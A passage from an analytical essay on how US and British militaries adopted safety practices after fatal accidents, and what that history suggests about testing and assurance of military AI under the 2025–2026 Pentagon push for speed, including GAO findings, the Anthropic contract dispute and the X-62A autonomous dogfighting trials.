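Britain made a similar change after a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, a set of documents meant to show that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for many years. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority, with power over aviation in all three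 services.

### Does the pattern hold?

The table uses the five levels of adoption. The codings are rough judgements, and another reader might move several of them by a level.

| Case | Trigger | Main mechanism | Time taken | Level reached | Who suffered from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Loss of the *Thresher* | Shock, with Congress watching | 2 months to start, 11 years to a full manual | 5 | Submariners and shipyard civilians |
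| Naval Reactors | Fear that one accident would end the programme | Maverick with civilian backing and control of careers | Strict almost from the start in 1948 | 5 | Nobody in a reactor accident at sea; crews and ports were at risk |
| Naval aviation procedures | Hundreds of deaths a year | Service leaders changing a culture | 8 years from Flatley's report to NATOPS | 4, later 5 | Naval aircrew |
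| Coded nuclear locks | A congressional tour | Civilian intervention | 18 months to an order; perhaps 15 more years for Minuteman | 2 at first outside Europe | Nobody; potentially millions |
| DOT&E | Weapons that did not work | Civilian intervention by Congress | 13 years from proposal to law, 2 more to fill the post | 3 | Troops and taxpayers |
| Live-fire testing | The Bradley dispute | Maverick and Congress | About 3 years | 3 | Vehicle crews in a future war |
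| Patriot crew training | Two shootdowns | Shock | Little change after 14 years | 2 | British and US Navy aircrew |
| British military airworthiness | The Nimrod fire | Shock, then an independent review | Under 4 years | 4 | British service personnel |

Services adopted safety practices most fully where their own people had died in accidents that investigators could explain. Where the victims were outsiders, or no one had died yet, politicians could get orders issued, offices created and money provided, but had more trouble changing what units did. Naval Reactors is the exception. Eight cases chosen for their fame can't prove a general rule, and they are not independent, since the same congressional committee was involved in three of them.

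The common-sense explanation also has to specify that the deaths happen together. Between 2010 and 2019 the US Army and Marine Corps had 3,753 accidents with tactical vehicles outside combat. In 2021 GAO counted 123 deaths in these accidents, almost as many as on the *Thresher*, and found that units were still applying basic precautions inconsistently. The victims were the services' own people, and the causes, such as speeding and poor supervision, were well known. But the deaths were spread over ten years, a few at a time, and no single accident forced a service to rebuild its training.

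AI failures will differ widely on these points. If an uncrewed aircraft collides with a crewed one and kills a service's own pilots, the service should respond strongly if the pattern holds. If a targeting model kills civilians, the deaths may become public, but officers can argue about whether the model, the data or the analyst was at fault. If a model misses a vehicle in a video, there may be nothing to investigate. A service that learns only from the deaths of its own members would therefore test the AI that flies beside its pilots much more carefully than the AI that chooses targets.

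Even this pattern may be too hopeful, because successful safety programmes leave better records than failed ones. Much of what outsiders know about SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors comes from admirals who ran these programmes and were invited to explain their success. Historians usually don't write about an office that a service closed after two years, or a test that a yard stopped when it fell behind. The *Thresher*'s ultrasound tests would probably be just as obscure if the submarine had not sunk.

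## What civilian leaders and Congress have ordered on military AI

When a service had no deaths of its own to learn from, politicians usually had to push it to change. American politicians and their appointees have issued orders on military AI since 2012. Until 2025 they mostly asked for care. Since then, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has mostly asked for speed, while Congress and President Trump have each asked for both care and speed.

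### From Directive 3000.09 to the Responsible AI plan

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. These weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban them, but designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", an amount the directive does not fix. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Testers must also check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after any later change, so the directive already requires a form of re-testing after updates, at least for weapons. The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept its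 main requirements.

The February 2020 ethical principles covered all military AI, and a 2021 memorandum added six tenets for carrying them out. The 2022 Responsible AI plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort. None of these documents had much force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review, told NPR that the department had signalled that people should implement the tenets. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

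### The turn to speed

Hegseth started with the testing office, DOT&E, which he ordered in May 2025 to shrink from 94 government staff to 46 and to give up its contractors. (Steckler's figure of a cut of nearly 74 per cent apparently counts the contractors too.) Hegseth said that the office had been doing redundant work that no law required, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. That is about 2 per cent of the $13.4 billion that the department requested for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Six months before the order, DOT&E had issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which about half as many government staff must now apply alongside the office's other testing work.

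In August 2025 the department had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy defence secretary. The CDAO's office had already lost many of its senior leaders and technical staff that year. A defence official told MeriTalk that the move would not add layers of review.

The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 went much further. Hegseth described military AI as a race, wrote that "speed wins", and told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He may have meant how well AI systems do what their users want, or only agreement among Pentagon offices, which is what officials often mean by the word. Either way, an officer who wants to wait for more testing has to argue against the defence secretary.

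Hegseth put the CDAO in charge of meeting the 30-day target for new models and made a vendor's ability to meet it a primary criterion for buying. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" as a blocker, along with contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles are not statutes, though it is unclear whether the board could override the directive's own waiver procedure. The board cannot waive the law that requires a DOT&E report before full production of a major weapon.

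The same under secretary therefore now oversees the office responsible for trustworthy AI, receives monthly reports on how quickly AI projects are moving, and runs the board that removes obstacles to them, whereas the Navy kept such jobs separate in SUBSAFE.

Hegseth also tied funding to speed. The Pentagon's budget analysts are to review any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI and consider adjusting its resources. The CDAO is to rank AI projects across the department by speed and impact, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Usage is a risky measure for a targeting aid, because an analyst's continued use of a program would count as success even if she never saw what it missed.

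The strategy still includes testing. It calls for continuous field experiments with feedback in days, and one of its seven leading projects is meant to improve simulation. A good simulator could let testers try a new model against snow, smoke and decoys overnight. But Hegseth wants experiments mainly to find out what AI can do for a unit, and he names no one to decide when it should be withdrawn.

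### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy gave the department until 8 July 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept the new language. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

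Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop both limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. By 1 October, however, an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

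Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about assurance. He said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he didn't rule the weapons out permanently. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, that existing law and policy already set limits, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

The officials had a strong case for making the decision themselves, since voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive and a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier disapproves of it. A usage limit is also a crude substitute for testing, because it would forbid an autonomous weapon that had passed every trial but allow a bad targeting aid as long as someone clicked "approve". But whether the models are reliable enough is a factual question that a court ruling on procurement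 law doesn't settle. If the companies may not set limits, the department has to, and the president has since told it to rewrite its main rule on autonomous weapons.

### Is delay a risk?

Hegseth made his most careful case for speed in a memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones, signed on 28 September 2026. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A base waiting for permission to use its defences can lose aircraft and people. Commanders must therefore weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

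To test this argument roughly, suppose that a base expects one damaging drone attack a year and that a new system would stop half of them. Each month of delay then lets through an average of 1/12 × 1/2, or about 0.04, more attacks. A month of testing is worth the delay if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of preventing an equally bad accident, such as shooting down a friendly helicopter. If approval takes six months and testing fills only one of them, the other five let through about 0.2 more attacks and may bring no benefit. Hegseth's case is therefore strong against queues and duplicated paperwork but much weaker against the tests themselves, especially for a new kind of system.

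Much of the memorandum is meant to shorten the queues for testing, approval and legal review. It directs offices to reuse one another's test data and to grant interim approval where testing has shown low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take ten days. ExecutiveGov also reports a principle that favors assurance work, that delivering a system counts as success only once operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

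Two rules in the counter-drone guidance could do harm if the department extended them to AI generally. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, but an official who approves one does not. And under the terms in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review unless "a material change creates a new risk". Engineers can usually say what changed in a missile, but when a vendor retrains a model, nobody knows whether the change is material until somebody tests it. Requiring a new risk to be identified before another review could therefore prevent the only test that would reveal it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that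 Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November.

### What the president asked for in June

The administration's clearest orders for assurance are in NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. By 3 October, the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for TEVV. A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance was due the same day, along with a curriculum to teach staff what current AI can and cannot do. Trump also asked for a plan that would include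 an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum set the same deadline of 3 October for its changes to speed up procurement. An office short of staff would have to choose which of these jobs to do first, and the January strategy had already set that priority.

Trump also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which listed forbidden uses of AI and required agencies to test and monitor the riskier uses it allowed. A new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September. Until agencies have that policy, the assurance pillar is mostly a statement of intent.

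No public report up to early December 2026 appears to record whether the department had issued the new Directive 3000.09 or missed the deadline. The directive has always been public, and a 2023 defence act requires the department to tell Congress of any changes to it, so three months without public word of a new version suggests, but doesn't prove, that the update was late. It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether the NSA delivered good test methods on time, because the methods go first to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". Trump gave the job to an intelligence agency instead of DOT&E, which suggests that the methods may deal more with hacking and secrecy than with whether a model recognises a truck.

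The delay matters because the officers who write joint doctrine haven't waited. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and humans monitor, and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for unambiguous guidelines but supplies none. The revised directive would be the obvious place for them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the directive also needs updated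 definitions, because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The administration has issued at least one firm order for assurance since June. The software instruction that took effect in September requires developers to treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and to review it at least about as rigorously as code written by people, MeriTalk reported. Programmers already do this kind of checking, which probably made the order easier to issue than a rule that could keep a weapon off the battlefield.

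### What Congress put into law

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defence act in December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his strategy. Three of its sections require AI assurance or information about it. Section 1061 requires the department to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. Section 1533 requires a team led by the CDAO to write common standards for assessing AI models, covering their performance, testing and security. The department had to form the team by June 2026, has until June 2027 to produce the standards, and must assess its major AI systems against them by January 2028. Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior officials and officers to study where advanced AI is heading, its risks and how the department should govern it, and to report by 31 January 2027.

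These duties are set by law, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But they don't stop the department from fielding any system. A waiver of Directive 3000.09 remains valid after Congress is told about it, and section 1533 does not require the department to withdraw a system that does badly in its assessment. At the pace set in the January strategy, troops will have used several generations of models by the time the first assessments are complete.

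Having the CDAO lead the work creates another difficulty, because Congress has asked the office to write the standards while Hegseth has told it to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and remove obstacles. Congress took more care to protect DOT&E's independence in 1983.

Congress has since moved slightly towards assurance and much further towards speed. The House Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would set up a programme to track and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department, and a framework for deploying models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The tracking programme could be the more useful of the two for assurance, because a crew that sees a model misread a haystack has no particular reason to tell a crew in another service, and nobody can recognise a pattern spread across twenty units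 without collecting the reports. The Senate committee's bill asks for a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

The Senate committee would also authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. The Senate's section 917 would give the command its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The career fields fit Rosen's theory of innovation, and testers would learn a great deal from working every day with the people flying the drones. But the testers would answer to a commander whose reputation depended on getting autonomous systems into use, which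 is close to the arrangement that Congress created DOT&E to correct.

None of this was law by the autumn. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with the incident programme still in it. Eight days earlier the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, for reasons unrelated to AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the Pentagon still setting deadlines for the new command in early December. The Pentagon also planned to work with Congress that month on powers for the command, but the chairman of the House committee had cast doubt on whether the bill would support it, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets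 Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The AI provisions therefore seem to have still been proposals, and the incident programme could yet be dropped from the final text.

Congress wants speed as well as caution. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. Field (2026) compares the two chambers' bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and finds that lawmakers who are trying to rein in the Pentagon on other matters still mostly agree with it about innovation. In Avant's terms, a service's two masters, the executive branch and Congress, differ less over AI than they did over Vietnam. Both want AI quickly, though Congress also wants to be told about the problems.

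| Order | What it requires | Due | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January strategy | Newest models in use within 30 days of release | Since January 2026 | A primary criterion in choosing vendors |
| January strategy | "Any lawful use" clause in AI contracts | 8 July 2026 | A vendor that refuses may lose its business |
| Counter-drone memorandum | A decision on each request | 30 days | The defence secretary's office hears of delays |
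| June memorandum | Updated Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 | The president's order; no public sign of the update |
| June memorandum | Standard test methods | 3 October 2026 | Review by two White House officials |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | After a waiver | Congress can ask questions |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Standards for assessing AI models | June 2027 | Law, but no bar on fielding |
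| 2026 act, section 1535 | Report on advanced AI | 31 January 2027 | Law, but only a report |

### What GAO found in October 2026

Of the 2022 plan's 64 lines of effort, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Responsible AI Division, which oversees the plan within the CDAO's office, was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. That left one person for every 126 of the department's 378 uses of AI, though the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work.

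The council that brings the department's components together on Responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said they had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had run into problems in the meantime that the council might have helped solve. The lapse began before Trump returned to office, so his administration's preference for speed can't fully explain it. The division was small and easily diverted to other work even under leaders who wanted it to succeed.

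GAO also asked officials on ten AI projects, including ones that identify targets automatically, how they were applying the tenets. Most had taken at least first steps. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, KJZZ reported. Some projects were at an early stage, so some of these answers may improve. The sample is also so small that, even if GAO had drawn it at random, the true share of projects with misaligned requirements could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly three-quarters. The uncertainty about monitoring is still troubling, because a project that has not planned for monitoring may not record the data it needs.

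The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a written charter and address the division's staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Yet CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. There is also little reason for optimism in the department's response to an earlier recommendation, to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and promised in August 2024 to finish labelling the jobs by September 2026, if it got more money. A year later, it had given GAO no update. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act.

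### How well Posen's model fits

Much of the campaign for speed fits Posen's theory. Civilians wrote of their fear of falling behind a rival, and then moved posts and money. They put people they trusted in charge, such as Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, whom Hegseth chose to help lead the work on the new command. As the theory suggests, fear of a rival's AI led them to demand more AI of their own.

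Posen's model fits less well than it seems to, though, because it requires a service that objects, as Ellington did over fighters, and there is little public sign of a service chief protesting at being told to field AI faster. Services have never much liked DOT&E either, so cutting it probably pleased more officers than it upset. Hegseth's threat to the budgets of exercises without AI suggests that he expected some resistance, but it isn't evidence that any occurred. Motives other than fear of China are also possible. The administration has cut rules and offices in many parts of government where no foreign rival was involved, and Hegseth's strategy attacks "social ideology" in AI models as well as slowness. Dislike of bureaucracy might have led the administration to do much the same without a race.

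Civilians have intervened on AI assurance only by giving orders, which is a weak form of intervention. The best of these orders, such as the software instruction, reach the second of the five levels of adoption. At the third level, money and staff, the Pentagon has gone backwards since 2025, with DOT&E at half its former size and the Responsible AI Division mostly empty. No defence secretary is known to have delayed an AI system for failing a test when the service that wanted it objected. Nor has Congress found and protected an officer to champion AI assurance, as Rickover championed nuclear propulsion and Burton championed live-fire testing.

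This doesn't count heavily against Posen's theory, because his conditions for an intervention in favour of assurance have not been met. Few politicians yet seem to fear their own military's AI more than they fear adopting it late. Until that changes, a colonel with two good engineers to spare has orders that would justify assigning them to either deployment or testing. Deployment may raise her project in the ranking that the deputy secretary sees every month, while the first standards for judging the results of testing are not due until June 2027.

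## What the services have built for themselves

When that colonel decides where to put her two engineers, she will also consider what her service teaches, which jobs it rewards and which offices could stop her project. The services decide most of these things themselves, so their choices are a better test of Rosen's theory and the cultural accounts than orders from Washington are.

### What the services have written

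The Air Force has come closest to writing doctrine on AI. In April 2025 it issued a doctrine note, *Artificial Intelligence*, on what AI could do for air operations and where it can go wrong. Services use such notes for ideas not yet settled enough for a full manual, so officers can learn from this one, but it contains no procedures for their units to follow.

The Air Force also wrote a guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for officials who buy AI. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares the Army, Navy and Air Force and calls the guidebook's process the most structured available to any service's programme managers. It covers the steps from defining the problem to specifying what the contractor must deliver. But the guidebook is optional, and programme offices follow it inconsistently. One would expect a service that prizes checklists to make this one compulsory,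 so the cultural account is only partly right here. The Department of the Air Force also lists an AI strategy on a public web page, but only people with a military access card can open it.

The Department of the Navy, which oversees the Navy and the Marine Corps, approved a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence" in 2026. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the strategy adopts Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment and uses the average time between capturing new data and acting on it as its key measure. A unit could improve that figure by acting sooner on a wrong answer, so the measure is safe only if someone also counts errors.

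The same strategy proposes an "AI War Council" that would approve in advance how the rules on deploying AI should change in wartime. This could help assurance because officers who decide in peacetime which tests they can drop will probably choose better than those who decide under fire, provided that the council listens to testers.

The Marine Corps published its own AI strategy in 2024 and an implementation plan in 2025. Both are plans for adopting AI, and neither is doctrine for fighting with it.

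The Army mostly gets AI as a component of other systems. Courtney gives the example of a targeting aid for a ground combat vehicle. The office in charge of the vehicle also manages the aid and plans its tests around the vehicle. This is useful because testers should see the aid working with a crew on rough ground. But two offices can build similar aids without comparing how they fail. Project Linchpin is meant to give Army programmes common tools for developing models.

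None of the four services appears to have published a manual on how units should check which version of a model they are running, which tests that version has passed and who may switch it off. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) identifies four routes by which AI is nonetheless reaching units: programmes with senior sponsors, trials during exercises, tools that units adopt without permission, and updates pushed out during operations. She argues that in all four, the use of AI is growing faster than the services are developing doctrine and training for it.

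Kreps suggests a rule that would fit easily into a manual. If a model assigns high confidence to a target, the unit may act at once. Medium confidence requires a human review, and low confidence means collecting more information. Every recommendation would come with a record of the model's version and the supporting evidence. The rule depends on testing, though, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, such as labelling a haystack as a truck. Somebody has to check how often identifications with 95 per cent confidence are correct, and repeat the check after each update.

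### Which offices can refuse a system

Each of the four services has an agency that tests new equipment with ordinary crews. The Army's is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and the Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. These agencies answer to their service's leaders instead of to programme managers. Like DOT&E when it criticised the Predator, they can report that a system doesn't work, but other officials decide whether to field it.

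The power to refuse AI most often belongs to the officials who grant an "authority to operate", the approval that lets software run on a military network. They are mainly concerned with security, so a targeting model could meet all their requirements and still miss half the trucks it is supposed to find.

In February 2026, Navy and Marine officials discussed certifying AI as ordinary IT and the need to test it continuously. The ordinary IT process has the advantage of existing staff, forms and authority to reject products. But officials approve a product at a single point in time, and a vendor may change the model every few weeks. Courtney found that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. If a vendor released a new model every two months, a six-month review would end just as the third successor came out. The Army has an added difficulty because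 approval for its office network does not cover the equipment soldiers carry in the field.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a September 2026 instruction on software requires the services and other parts of the department to set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that it meets its performance benchmarks, and keep monitoring it in use. These requirements bear directly on accuracy and are more demanding than most earlier guidance. But each service judges for itself whether the results are good enough, so a service in a hurry can choose an easy benchmark.

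The services also disagree about what counts as proof. Courtney reports that each service's test authority sets its own standards for sample sizes, statistical methods and simulated attacks. Suppose the Air Force certifies a model that predicts when aircraft engines will fail, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's results. Some retesting is useful, because salt air and different engines could make the model less accurate, but repeating tests on the parts that haven't changed wastes the time of testers, who are scarce.

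Aviation has stronger checks. The Navy and the Air Force both have airworthiness authorities whose engineers must clear changes to an aircraft's flight controls, and pilots are used to waiting for them. An AI program that steers an aircraft therefore faces a stricter review than one that runs on an analyst's laptop, even if errors in the analyst's program could kill more people.

### New specialists and integration leads

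In December 2025 the Army created a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. It opened the field to volunteers from other specialities in January 2026 and planned to give them graduate-level training in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. The Navy had created an enlisted speciality for robotics in 2024. On 1 October 2026 the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to expand its robotics career fields further, according to the National Law Review.

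Hegseth wants every service to phase in such specialities. In September he said that the people who fight with autonomous systems would need institutional knowledge and careers of their own, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. He also argued, much as Rosen does, that civilians can supply urgency but that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures".

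These careers reward people for making AI work. That includes some assurance, because an officer who maintains a model will find faults in it. But a promotion board can count the systems she deployed much more easily than the failures she prevented. None of the new fields is specifically for testers. An officer who joined 49B as a major in 2026 would normally reach colonel in about 2038, so the first useful evidence will be the jobs the Army gives its new specialists.

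Each service chief also had to name an AI integration lead in 2026. This could help assurance, because somebody close to the chief would hear about failed tests. However, the January strategy ranks projects by speed and impact, so news of a deployment is more welcome than news of a delay for testing. A chief could easily correct this by asking every month how many models the service had withdrawn and why, as well as how many it had fielded.

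Outsiders may find it harder to see what the leads do. The CDAO's office, which oversees this work for the whole department, became the Super Intelligence Office in a rebranding that Trump ordered. Experts have urged it to publish the kind of information that the CDAO used to supply, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

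### Testing learned software in the air

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Since the 1990s, engineers have used it to imitate other aircraft. An extra computer between the pilot's controls and the F-16's own flight-control system makes the aircraft respond like a different design. The same arrangement lets experimental software fly the aircraft while the ordinary controls stay ready to take over.

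The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A to test software trained to dogfight by reinforcement learning. The software fought a very large number of simulated battles, received points for good results and gradually changed its behaviour to score more. In August 2020 one such program, made by a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. The result overstated the program's ability because it always had its opponent's exact position. It also won partly with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because the aircraft might collide.

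Before the software could fly near people, it had to learn the rules human pilots follow, including how far to stay from other aircraft and from the ground. DARPA's teams then increased the danger in stages. In December 2022 the software flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents, so there was no risk of hitting them. The aircraft did not always behave as it had in simulation, and engineers revised the programs. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended with passes in which the two aircraft approached nose to nose.

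Monitors on the X-62A could disconnect the experimental software if it exceeded set limits, and safety pilots on board could disconnect it with a switch. The automatic limits mattered because people react slowly. DARPA said that the X-62A and another aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision.

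DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed the switch during the dogfights and that the software had followed the rules, but it did not say who had won. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. That is an impressive pace for a crewed aircraft, and it suggests that a service with the right aircraft and staff can combine frequent updates with careful testing.

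The flights were too few to show that the software was reliable. Even if safety pilots had not intervened on any of the 21 flights, the software could still have needed intervention on as many as 13 per cent of flights in the long run. The limits and the switch made this uncertainty tolerable. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force's civilian secretary, rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight. He said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust such software to decide whether to fire weapons. One good flight is weak evidence that the software deserves that trust, and the tests had not involved real weapons or a real enemy trying to deceive it.

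The people who flew these tests were test pilots, so they had good career prospects and their colleagues' respect. They were also aboard the aircraft running the program they were testing. Few other testers of military AI have both advantages.

### One test for every model

The system that the Defense Innovation Unit began looking for in March 2026 would bring some of this discipline to software on the ground. The unit, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked for a "harness" into which testers could plug any company's model. Peck reports that it should break a complicated job into small tasks that testers can measure, establish what counts as a good score and present the results so that a decision maker can act on them. It must also not favor any vendor or type of model.

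A common harness would solve part of the problem Courtney describes. If the Army and the Navy ran the same test, each could interpret the other's scores. They would still need to agree on the score a model must reach, and their data would have to match. The DOT&E manual on testing AI requires the government to use test data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model can't pass because it was trained on the answers. But the services label and store their data differently, and Courtney expects testers to spend time converting it before they can begin.

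The harness would also help an officer justify stopping a model, because she could cite a score instead of a hunch, but it would not give her the authority to stop it. Owen West, who heads the unit that asked for the harness, now also leads the Pentagon's work on getting autonomous systems to troops quickly, so he has reasons to want the test to be both good and fast.

### A command for robots

The proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems comes closest to a new branch in Rosen's sense. Section 917 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would let the president create it under a four-star officer. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each set up a component under the command, with dedicated career paths, "promotion tracks" and training for people who work with these systems. The command would help train the forces, write their doctrine and supply units to regional commanders.

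Ukraine and Russia influenced the idea, since both have set up separate forces for unmanned systems. Senators on the committee chose a command after considering a new service and leaving the work with existing organisations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The arrangement might be temporary, since a committee aide told reporters that the command would hand the job of raising these forces to the services "sometime in the future", according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). An officer considering the new career would want to know when, because her own service's promotion boards would still decide whether she advanced.

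The commander would be the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems, and could set up test ranges, write test plans and decide whether a system was effective and suitable. An important exception is that DOT&E would keep its oversight of the programmes on its own list. The Pentagon would have to report every year on how well the command was testing, and could recommend changing that exception. Section 917 does not expressly stop a service from fielding a system that the commander has found ineffective.

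The command could also buy some of what it tested. A contract for experiments or first deployments could not exceed $20 million, enough for 4,000 drones at $5,000 each. The limit would not apply to systems already in a service's catalogue at an agreed price. The same officer could therefore ask for a drone, buy it, test it and write the tactics for it. This would speed up learning, as it did when Reeves could try an idea from Newport on the *Langley*, but few people would have a reason to publish a bad result.

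By early December 2026 the command had not been created. Section 917, which would permit the command but not require it, was in the Senate committee's bill but not in the House's. The president can create a combatant command under existing law, although the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Hegseth's version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, has a target date of 1 October 2027, and Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon planned to choose a nominee to lead it by early January.

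Funding was also uncertain. Hegseth wanted about $50 billion for autonomous systems from a $350 billion spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion for defence instead, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

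The Air Force's supporters have objected in terms close to Rosen's. In July the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quoted David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign. He wrote that autonomous vehicles "do not constitute an independent theory of victory" and are valuable only as part of a larger plan. The association wants drones developed alongside the crewed aircraft they will accompany. It has an interest in keeping drones in the Air Force, but its argument is sound for testing, because a drone that works well alone may behave badly next to a crewed fighter.

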